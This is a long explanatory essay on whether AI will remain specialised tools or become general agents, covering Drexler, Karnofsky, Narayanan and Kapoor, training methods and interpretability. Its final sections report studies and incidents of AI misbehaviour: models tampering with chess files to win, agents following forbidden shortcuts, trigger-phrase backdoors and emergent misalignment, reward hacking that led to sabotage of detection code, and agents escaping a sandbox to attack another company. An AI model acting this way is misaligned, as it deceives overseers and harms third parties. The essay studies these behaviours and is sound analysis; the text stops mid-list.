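Pinker also wrote that he knew of no projects to build an artificial general intelligence, and thought such a project would be commercially dubious. But DeepMind and OpenAI were already openly working towards one in 2018, and companies have since found general-purpose models very easy to sell.

His account of intelligence may still be right, but it doesn't show that AI will stay specialised. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay says its author once dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks", then studied cognitive science and found that the brain's own algorithms can look just as crude up close. The author concluded that narrow AI and brains differ in degree, and that a broad AI might come from joining many narrow parts in the right way. If human intelligence is also a collection of gadgets, then such a collection was enough to make humans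 the dominant species.

Kelly argues that a general mind would lose to specialised ones. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus on a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. In his view, human thinking is one of many specialised types and evolved to help a particular species survive. Because engineers must make trade-offs, a general mind will do each task worse than a system built for it. He observes that machines as a group now beat people at every physical feat, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

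He is right that intelligence has no single scale, but an AI would still be superhuman if it beat the best humans at most kinds of thinking, and it could do that while losing to specialised machines at all of them. Suppose that in each of ten fields the best human scores 60, a general AI 80 and the best specialised system 100. The general AI comes second in every field but is still superhuman in all of them. It could also use the specialised systems, as people use calculators. The trade-off is more persuasive as an economic argument, because buyers who need only one job done may prefer the system that scores 100.

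The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, cited in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, makes another economic argument. An AI that tried to turn itself into a superpower by itself would have to outpace the whole world economy, so it would do better to specialise, sell its services and buy what it needed. The essay treats this as a convincing argument against a sudden takeover by one machine. But it points out that becoming a product many people install would be one of the best strategies for an AI trying to spread, so success in the market might come before a takeover instead of replacing it.

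### Could specialised services replace a superhuman agent?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler works out in detail how AI could become extremely capable without becoming one dangerous agent. He proposes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task. His leading example is translation, where the task ends once the text is translated. The best possible translator might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all of that knowledge at the translation, and the system would have no reason to make plans about anything else.

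A chess engine such as Stockfish is narrow in its knowledge, its actions and its objective. The translator's actions and objective are just as narrow, but its knowledge covers the whole world, including people and power switches. If Drexler is right, broad knowledge alone does not make a system dangerous.

A collection of services could also develop new ones. One service would interpret what a customer wants, others would suggest designs and ask for clarification, and others would build the new system, test it and monitor it in use. Drexler argues that this could speed up AI research without limit. AI research consists of human tasks, so as AI lets people automate more and more human tasks, it will automate more and more of AI research. None of these steps needs a machine that rewrites itself. By the time anyone could build such a machine, people would already have superhuman services and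 little reason to want one.

Drexler then uses Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If the thesis is right, even a very intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal. Like the agent with the hour-long job, it would have little to gain by resisting shutdown or gathering resources.

He acknowledges that services could still help someone build a dangerous agent or give more power to people who already mean harm, and he thinks the conditions that prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging need more study. *AGI Safety Literature Review* also warns that a system of specialised tools might behave as an agent even if none of its parts does. A company could link one service that proposes business targets, a second that plans how to reach them, a third that carries out the plans and a fourth that reports the results to the first. Each service has a bounded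 task, but the loop would keep running until someone stopped it.

### Tools that advise and agents that act

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a simpler proposal in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. He thought the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action.

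Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't rewarded when people follow its advice, so it has no incentive to trick them into following it. According to the extract Gwern quotes, Karnofsky believed programmers could separate calculating from acting in nearly all software, and he expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

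Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps is far too simple to represent an AI that could, say, design a cure for a disease. Even the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, blended 107 algorithms, and it would have been hard to work out why it made a particular prediction. If a user cannot follow a plan of ten thousand steps, they cannot really check it before carrying it out. Choosing how to explain a plan is also an action, and a system that predicts how users will react could choose the explanation that gets the result it is scored on.

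The severity of this last problem depends on how designers score the advice. Suppose a plan is worth 80 points if the user follows it. An honest explanation would persuade the user half the time, and a misleading one nine times in ten.

| What the designers score | Honest explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What actually happens | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0.9 × 80 = 72 |
| What would happen if the user followed the plan | 80 | 80 |

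A system scored on what actually happens gains 32 points by misleading the user, but one scored in the second way gains nothing. Drexler recommends the second way, though he admits that competition may still favour products whose messages are perversely appealing. For instance, a consultancy that wants satisfied clients will probably measure how many of them take its advice.

Gwern argues that people will not be content with tools even if tools are safer. An investor would rather have profits than excellent advice about a share price that will be out of date in microseconds. Having a person approve each step also slows everything down. If a program takes ten seconds to find a trade and a person takes ten seconds to approve it, making the program a thousand times faster reduces the total only from 20 seconds to 10.01. Removing the person then reduces it to 0.01 seconds. Gwern finds it unsurprising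 that Knight Capital's staff could not stop their program in time, since a firm of that kind could not stay profitable if people checked each trade.

When a person and a machine work together, the person may eventually make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans and engines play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later the engine suggested moves and the human picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong move.

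Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, how long to think about a problem, and when to look something up or run an experiment will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, since it can give an answer and do nothing more. It should therefore never perform worse, provided it has enough data to learn when acting is a bad idea.

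That condition is demanding when mistakes are costly, and passengers have good reason to want pilots even if an autopilot could manage alone. Gwern accepts that the law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents, though he expects the pressure to continue. He shows that people will want systems that act, but a system can act without a broad goal. An agent that books a flight and then stops is still much like one of Drexler's services.

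*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees that companies are building agents because customers want them, but adds that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective. The companies' plans support the first claim. If the second is true, a company could not keep its agents narrow just by selling them for narrow jobs.

### Is AI a "normal" technology?

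*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more broadly that we should expect AI to follow familiar patterns. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not mean that AI will have little effect. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts, which they say tend to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

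Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is about the speed of AI's effects. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* separate three stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps people write code. Then people gradually adopt the products and change how they work. The slides describe a big gap between models and products, because a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it will be useful. Aalborg University's summary for a course on AI policy says that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions can keep people in control. The outline that Stephens reproduces in a post about the essay calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommends resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover, as the main defence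 against catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the paperclip story by arguing that people will not give a system important decisions until it has done well at less important ones, and that a machine which took its orders too literally would fail those early trials. This improves on Pinker's use of the record, because the system has to build its own record before it gets more power. The argument works well against a clumsy machine, but the trials would not stop Bostrom's treacherous one, which would pass them on purpose, or a machine whose faults appear only when the stakes are high.

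Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide in September 2025, and others have taken up their view. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly suggests that the belief that AI is unprecedented, which has guided investment and government policy, may be wrong. A reply by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), claims that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that has no bearing on whether they are right. When the reply appeared on LessWrong, a reader pointed out that the blogger Scott Alexander had already made much of the same case in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. In response, oliviahelens agreed that the two overlapped, but thought it useful to make the points again with another year of evidence.

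The comparison with electricity works best for the time it takes to reorganise a workplace. Factories had to install new machines and change their layouts to benefit from electric power, and hospitals and law firms will also need time to change their procedures. The comparison is weaker for how quickly the technology itself can spread, because a company can send a new model to millions of existing computers in a day. It is weakest for control, because electricity can kill people but does not choose a series of actions to reach a goal. Slow adoption would give people more time to find an agent's faults, but no assurance that they had found them all.

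### Where general-purpose models have replaced specialised ones

As of 2026, forecasts of a specialised future have had mixed results. Translation, which Drexler used as his example of a bounded service, is now one of many things a single language model can do, along with summarising contracts, describing photographs and writing computer programs. Drexler was right that broad knowledge would help with translation, but he published his report before companies discovered that training one large model and adapting it could be much cheaper than building a separate system for every task.

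The change has gone much less far in work that needs fast reactions, exact calculation or a regulator's approval:

| Work | What does it in 2026 | What favours that choice |
|---|---|---|
| Translating, summarising and answering questions | Often a general-purpose model | One model covers many requests, and knowledge of one subject helps with others |
| Writing software | Increasingly agents built on general-purpose models | The agent can run the program and see whether it works |
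| Searching for better algorithms | A general-purpose model inside a specialised search, as in AlphaEvolve | The model suggests changes and an automatic test rejects the bad ones |
| Playing chess at the highest level | A specialised engine | Fast and exact search |
| Driving taxis without a supervisor | A dedicated driving system, as at Waymo | Quick reactions, special sensors and long testing |
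| Keeping an airliner at its altitude | A hand-written autopilot | Regulators can trace its code to written requirements |
| Reading medical scans | Mostly devices for a particular use | Makers need authorisation for that use |

General models can be poor substitutes for simple software. In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets, for example, the agents at first got most of their arithmetic problems wrong, though a calculator program could have solved them. Kelly's trade-off is real and gives people a lasting reason to keep specialised systems.

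But AI as a whole can become more general even if specialised systems remain in use. A general agent can do arithmetic most efficiently by running a calculator, and play chess best by running Stockfish. Companies can therefore build something close to Drexler's collection of services and put a general-purpose agent in charge of it. Stockfish would still only play chess, but the agent might be able to see the computer's files, send messages and start other programs. Stockfish's long record of harmless games is no evidence about how the agent would use those abilities.

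## Are today's language models designed, emulated or evolved?

Companies now build general-purpose agents on large language models, which do not fit neatly into any of the three routes. Engineers design the training set-up, but the model gets most of its habits from learning to imitate human writing and from further training that keeps whatever behaviour scores well. Calling the model "designed" therefore describes only the set-up.

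### How people make a language model

Engineers begin by writing the architecture, the fixed pattern of calculations that turns text into a prediction of what comes next. They also choose the model's size. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, in 126 layers. The parameters start out random, so at first the model produces gibberish.

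In pretraining, the next step, a training program gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. The program then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made the true next token more likely, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. This method is called gradient descent.

Suppose the passage is "The cat sat on the", the next word is "mat", and the model scores only three candidate words. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Gradient descent then raises the right word's score by 1 minus its probability, and lowers each other word's score by that word's probability.

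| Word | Score | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1.0 | 33% | +0.67 | 60% |
| floor | 1.5 | 55% | −0.55 | 30% |
| moon | 0.0 | 12% | −0.12 | 10% |

In a real model, the program changes the parameters that produce the scores, in much smaller steps. Meta trained Llama 3.1 this way on more than 15 trillion tokens. No one programmed in any grammar or the fact that cats sit on mats.

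A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so companies train it further. They train it on examples of good answers. They also ask people to choose the answer they prefer from a pair, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its scores as a reward. For mathematics and programming, the model writes out long chains of reasoning, and training reinforces the ones that reach a correct answer. Finally, companies write instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

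| Step | What people choose | What they do not choose | Closest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training program | Size, layout, objective | How the model will use its layers | Designed |
| Pretraining | The text and the length of training | What the parameters come to represent | Emulated, but in behaviour only |
| Training on preferences | Example answers, guidance for the people who rate | Which trait of an answer earned the approval | Evolved, by breeding |
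| Training on tasks | The tasks and the tests | The method the model uses to pass | Evolved, by breeding |
| Written instructions | The wording | How much weight the model gives them | Designed |

Training can add traits that nobody requested. In one harmless example, *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. The pretrained Llama models were closer to human writers, so the difference seems to come from the later training, though companies probably didn't intend it.

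### Is imitation a kind of emulation?

In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, pretraining simulates human writers rather than emulating them, because it copies their words and not their brains. A language model would therefore not automatically have the motives of a copied brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this point in the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a bar will say. Learning this doesn't make her drunk, and being drunk would make her predictions worse. They think a model likewise doesn't become kind by learning to predict kind people.

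The argument weakens a fear as well as a hope, because a model that can write a murderer's confession need not be murderous. But it is mainly about what goes on inside the model. A model that controls a computer and acts out a character who fears being switched off could do the same damage whether or not the fear is real. The critics' point that a designed AI has no ancestors is also less reassuring for a language model than for a chess engine, because a language model imitates the writing of people, who did evolve, and that writing is full of rivalry and self-preservation.

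Training a model to imitate people does not limit it to human ability, either. In Mounk's *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares gives the example of a nurse's notes. The nurse can record what happened after a dose of epinephrine by looking at the patient, but a model that predicts the notes has to infer the drug's effect. Soares accepts that this doesn't prove language models will become superhuman.

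### Is reward training a kind of selection?

Training on rewards resembles breeding more closely than pretraining does. Suppose a model gives honest and flattering answers equally often, and people approve of 60 per cent of the honest ones and 80 per cent of the flattering ones. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its approval rate, the ratio of flattering to honest answers grows by a third every round, in the same way that faster-copying programs outgrew slower ones and took over a computer. Flattering answers make up 81 per cent of the total after five rounds and 95 per cent after ten.

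Real training includes safeguards that this example leaves out. Companies often penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, and they can tell the people rating its answers to mark down flattery. But like dog breeders, they can select against a trait only after they notice it.

### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares sum up this account of training in their second chapter's title, "Grown, Not Crafted". Engineers can read the training program's code, but *Why does gradient descent matter?* points out that this code is the machinery for growing the AI, not the AI itself. A language model has no faulty line of code that programmers could find and correct when it misbehaves, as they can with ordinary software.

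People who don't want to stop AI development describe training in much the same way. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, compares it to growing a plant. The grower chooses the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg made a similar comparison with a tomato plant.

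If nobody wrote a model's drives, the critics cannot conclude that it has no unwanted ones just because people built it for a purpose. Training rewards behaviour, and different drives can lead to the same behaviour. Soares told Spencer Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, that approval from users might teach a model either to help people or to flatter them as much as possible, because the two may look alike in the training data. He compares this with the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to nourishing food but began to damage people's health once they could manufacture biscuits.

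Greenberg objected that models had become much better behaved between GPT-3 and GPT-5. Soares replied that we should expect this whether the models have acquired the right aims or only aims that coincide with them during training. He is right about behaviour in familiar situations. But good behaviour in many situations unlike a model's training is some evidence that it has the right aims, since a crude substitute ought to fail in some of them.

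Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company aims to automate human work, complain that the book relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. The complaint doesn't affect the book's account of how models are made, which Amodei accepts. It applies more to the claim that the resulting drives would be strange and strong enough to kill everyone. Training methods show that unwanted drives are possible, but not how common or dangerous they would be.

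### How far is training like evolution?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison with evolution has misled people. One version of it holds that human abilities leapt ahead in a very short time by evolution's standards, so AI abilities will too. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap happened because people began to pass on knowledge through culture. Before that, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genes once. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a brain learned were passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes.

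Pope argues that AI companies avoid waste on that scale by putting most of their computing into training one large model directly. He compares evolution to a car company that fitted landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* objects that if we ignored every past case whose mechanism differed from AI's, we would have almost no past cases left. This is a fair general warning, but Pope has identified a specific difference that matters. He also accepts that AI could improve very quickly for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research.

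Pope makes a separate objection about motives. Evolution could not make our ancestors want to spread their genes, because they did not know what genes were. It could only give them appetites that usually had that effect. Human values appear throughout a language model's training text, and gradient descent changes the model itself, so engineers can directly reward behaviour that reflects those values. This makes it easier to train a model to have the intended values, although a model can represent a value without acting on it.

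Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent is more direct, but they draw the opposite conclusion in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. They argue that this left no room for a complete guide to lying, so evolution sometimes produced people who really care about honesty, which was simpler. Llama 3.1's parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly a thousand times as much. Gradient descent therefore has room to produce a huge number of separate habits that make a model seem honest without caring about honesty.

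Neither side has measured which effect is stronger. The size of the genome is suggestive, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that gradient descent also favours simple solutions to some extent. A single habit of telling the truth may be simpler than thousands of separate habits of appearing truthful.

Critics can also point out that a language model doesn't reproduce. Its parameters change, but copies of it don't compete to leave offspring, so training gives it no direct reason to value its own survival. For this reason, *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training with selective breeding instead of natural selection, much as Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domestic animals. The argument rules out an inherited survival instinct, but a model could still try to survive in order to finish a task.

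### Can people inspect what they have grown?

Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that engineers have a great advantage over anyone who tries to influence a human or an animal, because they can read and change every parameter of a model and nobody can do the equivalent with a brain. A person can hide a wish for years, but they argued that gradient descent would tend to dismantle a model's secret plan and use its circuitry for something that improved the model's training score.

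This works best if the plan puts the model at some disadvantage. A model that behaved well only to get released, like Bostrom's treacherous machine, would earn the same reward as one that really cared about people, so the reward alone would not lead gradient descent to favour either. A slight disadvantage, such as the extra calculation needed to keep up the pretence, might lead it to favour the honest model, but nobody knows how reliably.

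Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the parameters is very different from understanding them. He agreed that having them gives reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of research undermined that hope. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had told the British parliament that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of opaque models. According to *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, researchers who study the insides of models at leading AI companies flatly rejected this.

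Those researchers have made progress. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million "features" in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. These are patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or music that expresses discontent. When researchers amplified the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They have also traced short chains of reasoning. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated "Texas" and then "Austin". In one test, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of these methods.

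But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, in which case 30 million would be about 3 per cent of them. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, suggested that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would help, alongside other methods. That would probably catch a common fault, but could easily miss a plan that the model forms only in rare circumstances. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests such safety work, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models for unwanted aims "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports.

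### Two proposals for a safer design

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, disagree about how dangerous AI is. But both want to replace the current kind of model with one whose behaviour depends more on design.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, trace the danger to both main kinds of training, reward and imitation. Rewards can teach an agent to exploit any gap between the stated goal and the intended one, as people exploit loopholes in the law. In the extreme case, the agent takes control of the system that issues its rewards and keeps people from taking it back. Bengio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this strategy maximises reward wherever it is possible, although trained models seldom find the best strategy. Imitation can pass on human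 deceit and self-preservation, and ordinary human flaws become more dangerous in a system that can run many copies of itself and share information quickly between them.

They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world but does not pursue goals in it. One part generates theories that might account for the data, and the other uses those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. An ordinary language model trained on advertisements for a miracle diet learns to write more of them. A Scientist AI would try to explain each advertisement by weighing the theory that the diet works against the theory that the author wants to sell it.

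The system's training objective would not depend on what happens after it answers, which is meant to keep it from influencing events. It could also forecast events in an imagined world where it did not exist, so that it would gain nothing by making a prediction come true. This resembles Drexler's remedy for misleading advice.

Bengio and colleagues would also use the system to check other AIs. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action will do harm, and block the action if that chance is too high. The limit would have to be very strict, because an agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. The proposal is a research plan, and nobody has shown that a system of this kind can match the best agents. Even if it could, a company might make it part of an agent, as it might with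 Drexler's services.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds a different kind of AI. He thinks language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. One of his arguments is that they produce one token at a time, so errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking an answer irretrievably off course, an answer of 1,000 tokens has only a 37 per cent chance of staying on course (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The argument is weakest in assuming that errors are irretrievable, because models that write out their reasoning can notice a mistake and go back.

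In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun described a system that learns to predict the results of its actions and then picks the plan with the lowest penalty score. Engineers would write some of the scoring rules themselves, and later training could not change those rules. A household robot might have a built-in limit on how fast it can move a knife near a person. The robot would reject any plan that broke the limit, whatever task its owner had set.

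This is much stronger control than rewarding good answers and hoping that the system applies the lesson in new situations. But the robot would still rely on learned abilities to recognise a person and predict where the knife will go. If it mistakes a child under a blanket for a cushion, the limit does not apply. Limits on speed or force are fairly easy to write down, but a rule against manipulating people would depend almost entirely on what the system had learned about manipulation.

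### Which sense of "designed" does the critics' argument need?

LeCun's proposal shows a problem with the argument he made with Zador, that AI lacks a survival instinct because it never evolved. The argument is nearly sound for a hand-written program, which has only the drives its programmers put there, deliberately or by mistake. But language models are not hand-written, and LeCun himself thinks they are too hard to control. The future systems he trusts would have their main limits written by hand.

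Language models meet the broader definition of "designed", since people build them for a chosen purpose. That doesn't establish the critics' conclusion, because the purpose doesn't determine which drives a model acquires in learning to serve it. The conclusion would hold if engineers could reliably control which drives training produces, or find and remove the ones they don't want, even if they didn't write every rule.

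Today's models only partly meet that standard. Companies can usually change a model's habit once they have noticed it, and they can study the model with tools no animal breeder ever had. But they cannot yet list a model's drives or show that it lacks a particular one, so they still have to judge it largely by what it does.

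## What have general-purpose AI agents done when given a narrow task?

Language models told to win at chess have tampered with the game, and in July 2026 agents taking a security test broke into another company's computers. In the cases outsiders have examined most closely, the agents overstepped their limits to succeed at their assigned task. There is much less evidence that they were pursuing survival or power for its own sake.

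### Cheating at chess

Early in 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, told seven language models to win against Stockfish. The models had almost no chance of doing so by normal play. They entered their moves by typing commands on a computer, as Fortune (2025) explained, so they could use it for other things too. TIME reported the results of hundreds of trials with each model:

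| Model | Tried to cheat without a hint | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 37% | Succeeded in 6% of trials |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% | Never succeeded |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | Tried after researchers dropped hints |
| OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 0% | None reported |

In one game against the chess engine Stockfish, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It changed the file that stored the pieces' positions, and Stockfish resigned.

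Stockfish could not have cheated in return, because it can only choose moves, and it treated the altered file as another position to score. The language model was a much weaker player but had more ways to win, because it had none of the four features that confine an engine. It could run commands, it had some knowledge of how computers store games, its goal was a sentence that did not mention the board, and its training covered far more than chess.

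Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, called the percentages approximate because companies change their models without telling anyone. o1-preview had cheated more in preliminary tests than it did later, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. That would support the critics' view that companies correct the faults they notice. But a later OpenAI model, o3, also cheated without being given a hint, according to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026).

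Some press coverage was exaggerated. In *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, López and Alfaro objected to reports that seemed to credit the models with a basic form of consciousness. Palisade's own researchers told readers not to infer that machines were about to take over the earth.

A fairer test would make an honest win possible and make it clear that the agent should do its own work. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, tried to do this for ten kinds of task, from chess to protein design. The team includes Hendrycks, who had earlier argued that competition favours selfish AI. Each agent could come across a clue to a shortcut, such as a file containing someone else's answer. Finding the clue did not count as cheating, but following it did. In the board games, the agent started from a favourable position at chess or Go against another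 model, and it cheated if it tried to consult an engine. The table gives the results for eight of the nine agents:

| Agent | Cheating at board games | Average over ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
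| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

How often agents cheat depends heavily on how the task is worded. Phan and colleagues repeated another researcher's chess test, which had asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when they instead asked the agents to show their ability against other players. Some of the cheating in Palisade's study may therefore have come from models that took "win" to mean "win by any method". Adding "Don't cheat!" to a task also reduced cheating but did not reliably stop it.

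The software that connects a model to its tools also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark cheated in 42 per cent of cases with its maker's software and 97 per cent with a general-purpose alternative (an average that leaves out one category). These percentages therefore describe a model in a particular set-up. A low score shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that the researchers had planned.

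A model's actions can contradict its words, which was the weakness of Thorstad's test of GPT-4o. In one case, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for what it had been told was an assessment of its ability. After seven of its designs failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, and in its next action it opened the file.

Greater ability seems to have made agents more likely to cheat in some respects. On matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than three newer agents and were less likely to use the ones they found. But Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newest models in the test, scored low, which suggests that more capable models don't necessarily cheat more.

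### Does narrow training stay narrow?

Training a language model to show one narrow fault can change much of its other behaviour. Training a chess engine on chess doesn't carry this risk, because the engine has no other behaviour.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw that it did not mention. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming. On eight selected questions it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, and some of them said that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 6 per cent on a wider set of questions. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, and used several controls to find out what caused it:

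| Training examples | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, with no warning to the user | Often harmful or hostile |
| Secure code | Normal |
| Flawed code that the user had requested for a security class | Normal |
| Flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase | Harmful mainly when the question contained the phrase |

The classroom control is the most revealing, because the code was just as flawed but nobody was deceived. The trigger experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on testing, because a tester who did not know the phrase would see a well-behaved model. The team published the work in *Nature* in January 2026 and reported rates of up to about 50 per cent in some models.

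One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would write such replies. Suppose, with invented figures, that it initially gives 99 per cent weight to a careful assistant, whose replies are flawed 1 per cent of the time, and 1 per cent to a malicious one, whose replies are flawed 90 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed reply raises the malicious character's weight to 48 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both characters are equally likely to supply it, so the weights stay the same.

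Gradient descent does not work through Bayes' rule in this way, but later research supports the general idea. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity inside such models that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and strengthening it made a model behave worse. Training on a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour undid most of the damage. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same broad effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport, so the effect is not limited to insecure code.

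Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the spread of misalignment beyond the narrow task as broad but uneven across test questions. They found moderate to high overlap between the changes that narrow training made to a model's internal activity on the training examples and on the test questions, which suggests that much the same internal change affects both. None of the other training schedules they tried taught the narrow task as well while doing less harm to the model's wider behaviour.

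In a study published in November 2025, Anthropic tested whether a model that learned to cheat during training, which researchers call reward hacking, would also misbehave in other ways. Anthropic gave the model hints about how to trick its tests, then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also engaged in deception and sabotage, though nobody had trained it to do either. When researchers asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 per cent of the time.

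Forbidding the model to cheat made the wider damage worse if training still rewarded cheating. Telling it that cheating was acceptable in this exercise prevented most of the damage, although the model still cheated. This fits the explanation about character, because a model that cheats with permission is not disobeying anyone. Ordinary safety training improved the model's behaviour in conversation, but not on many of the tasks where it acted as an agent.

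Anthropic chose tasks on which it knew a model could cheat, so the study does not show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way. This has happened at least once outside such experiments. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

These findings weaken Drexler's argument that a translator with broad knowledge would be safe because its training would direct all that knowledge at translation. The argument may hold for a system trained only to translate and able only to return text, but it is doubtful for a general-purpose model adapted to translation, because a fault in the narrow training could affect how the model behaves outside translation.

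The findings partly support Thorstad's view that modern systems apply what they have learned to new situations, but the systems apply bad lessons as well as good ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do. Some of the agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model.

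The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, sent two people to OpenAI, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined them. They spent six days there and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models and could remove confidential material from the report. The main events were as follows:

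- **May:** OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training.
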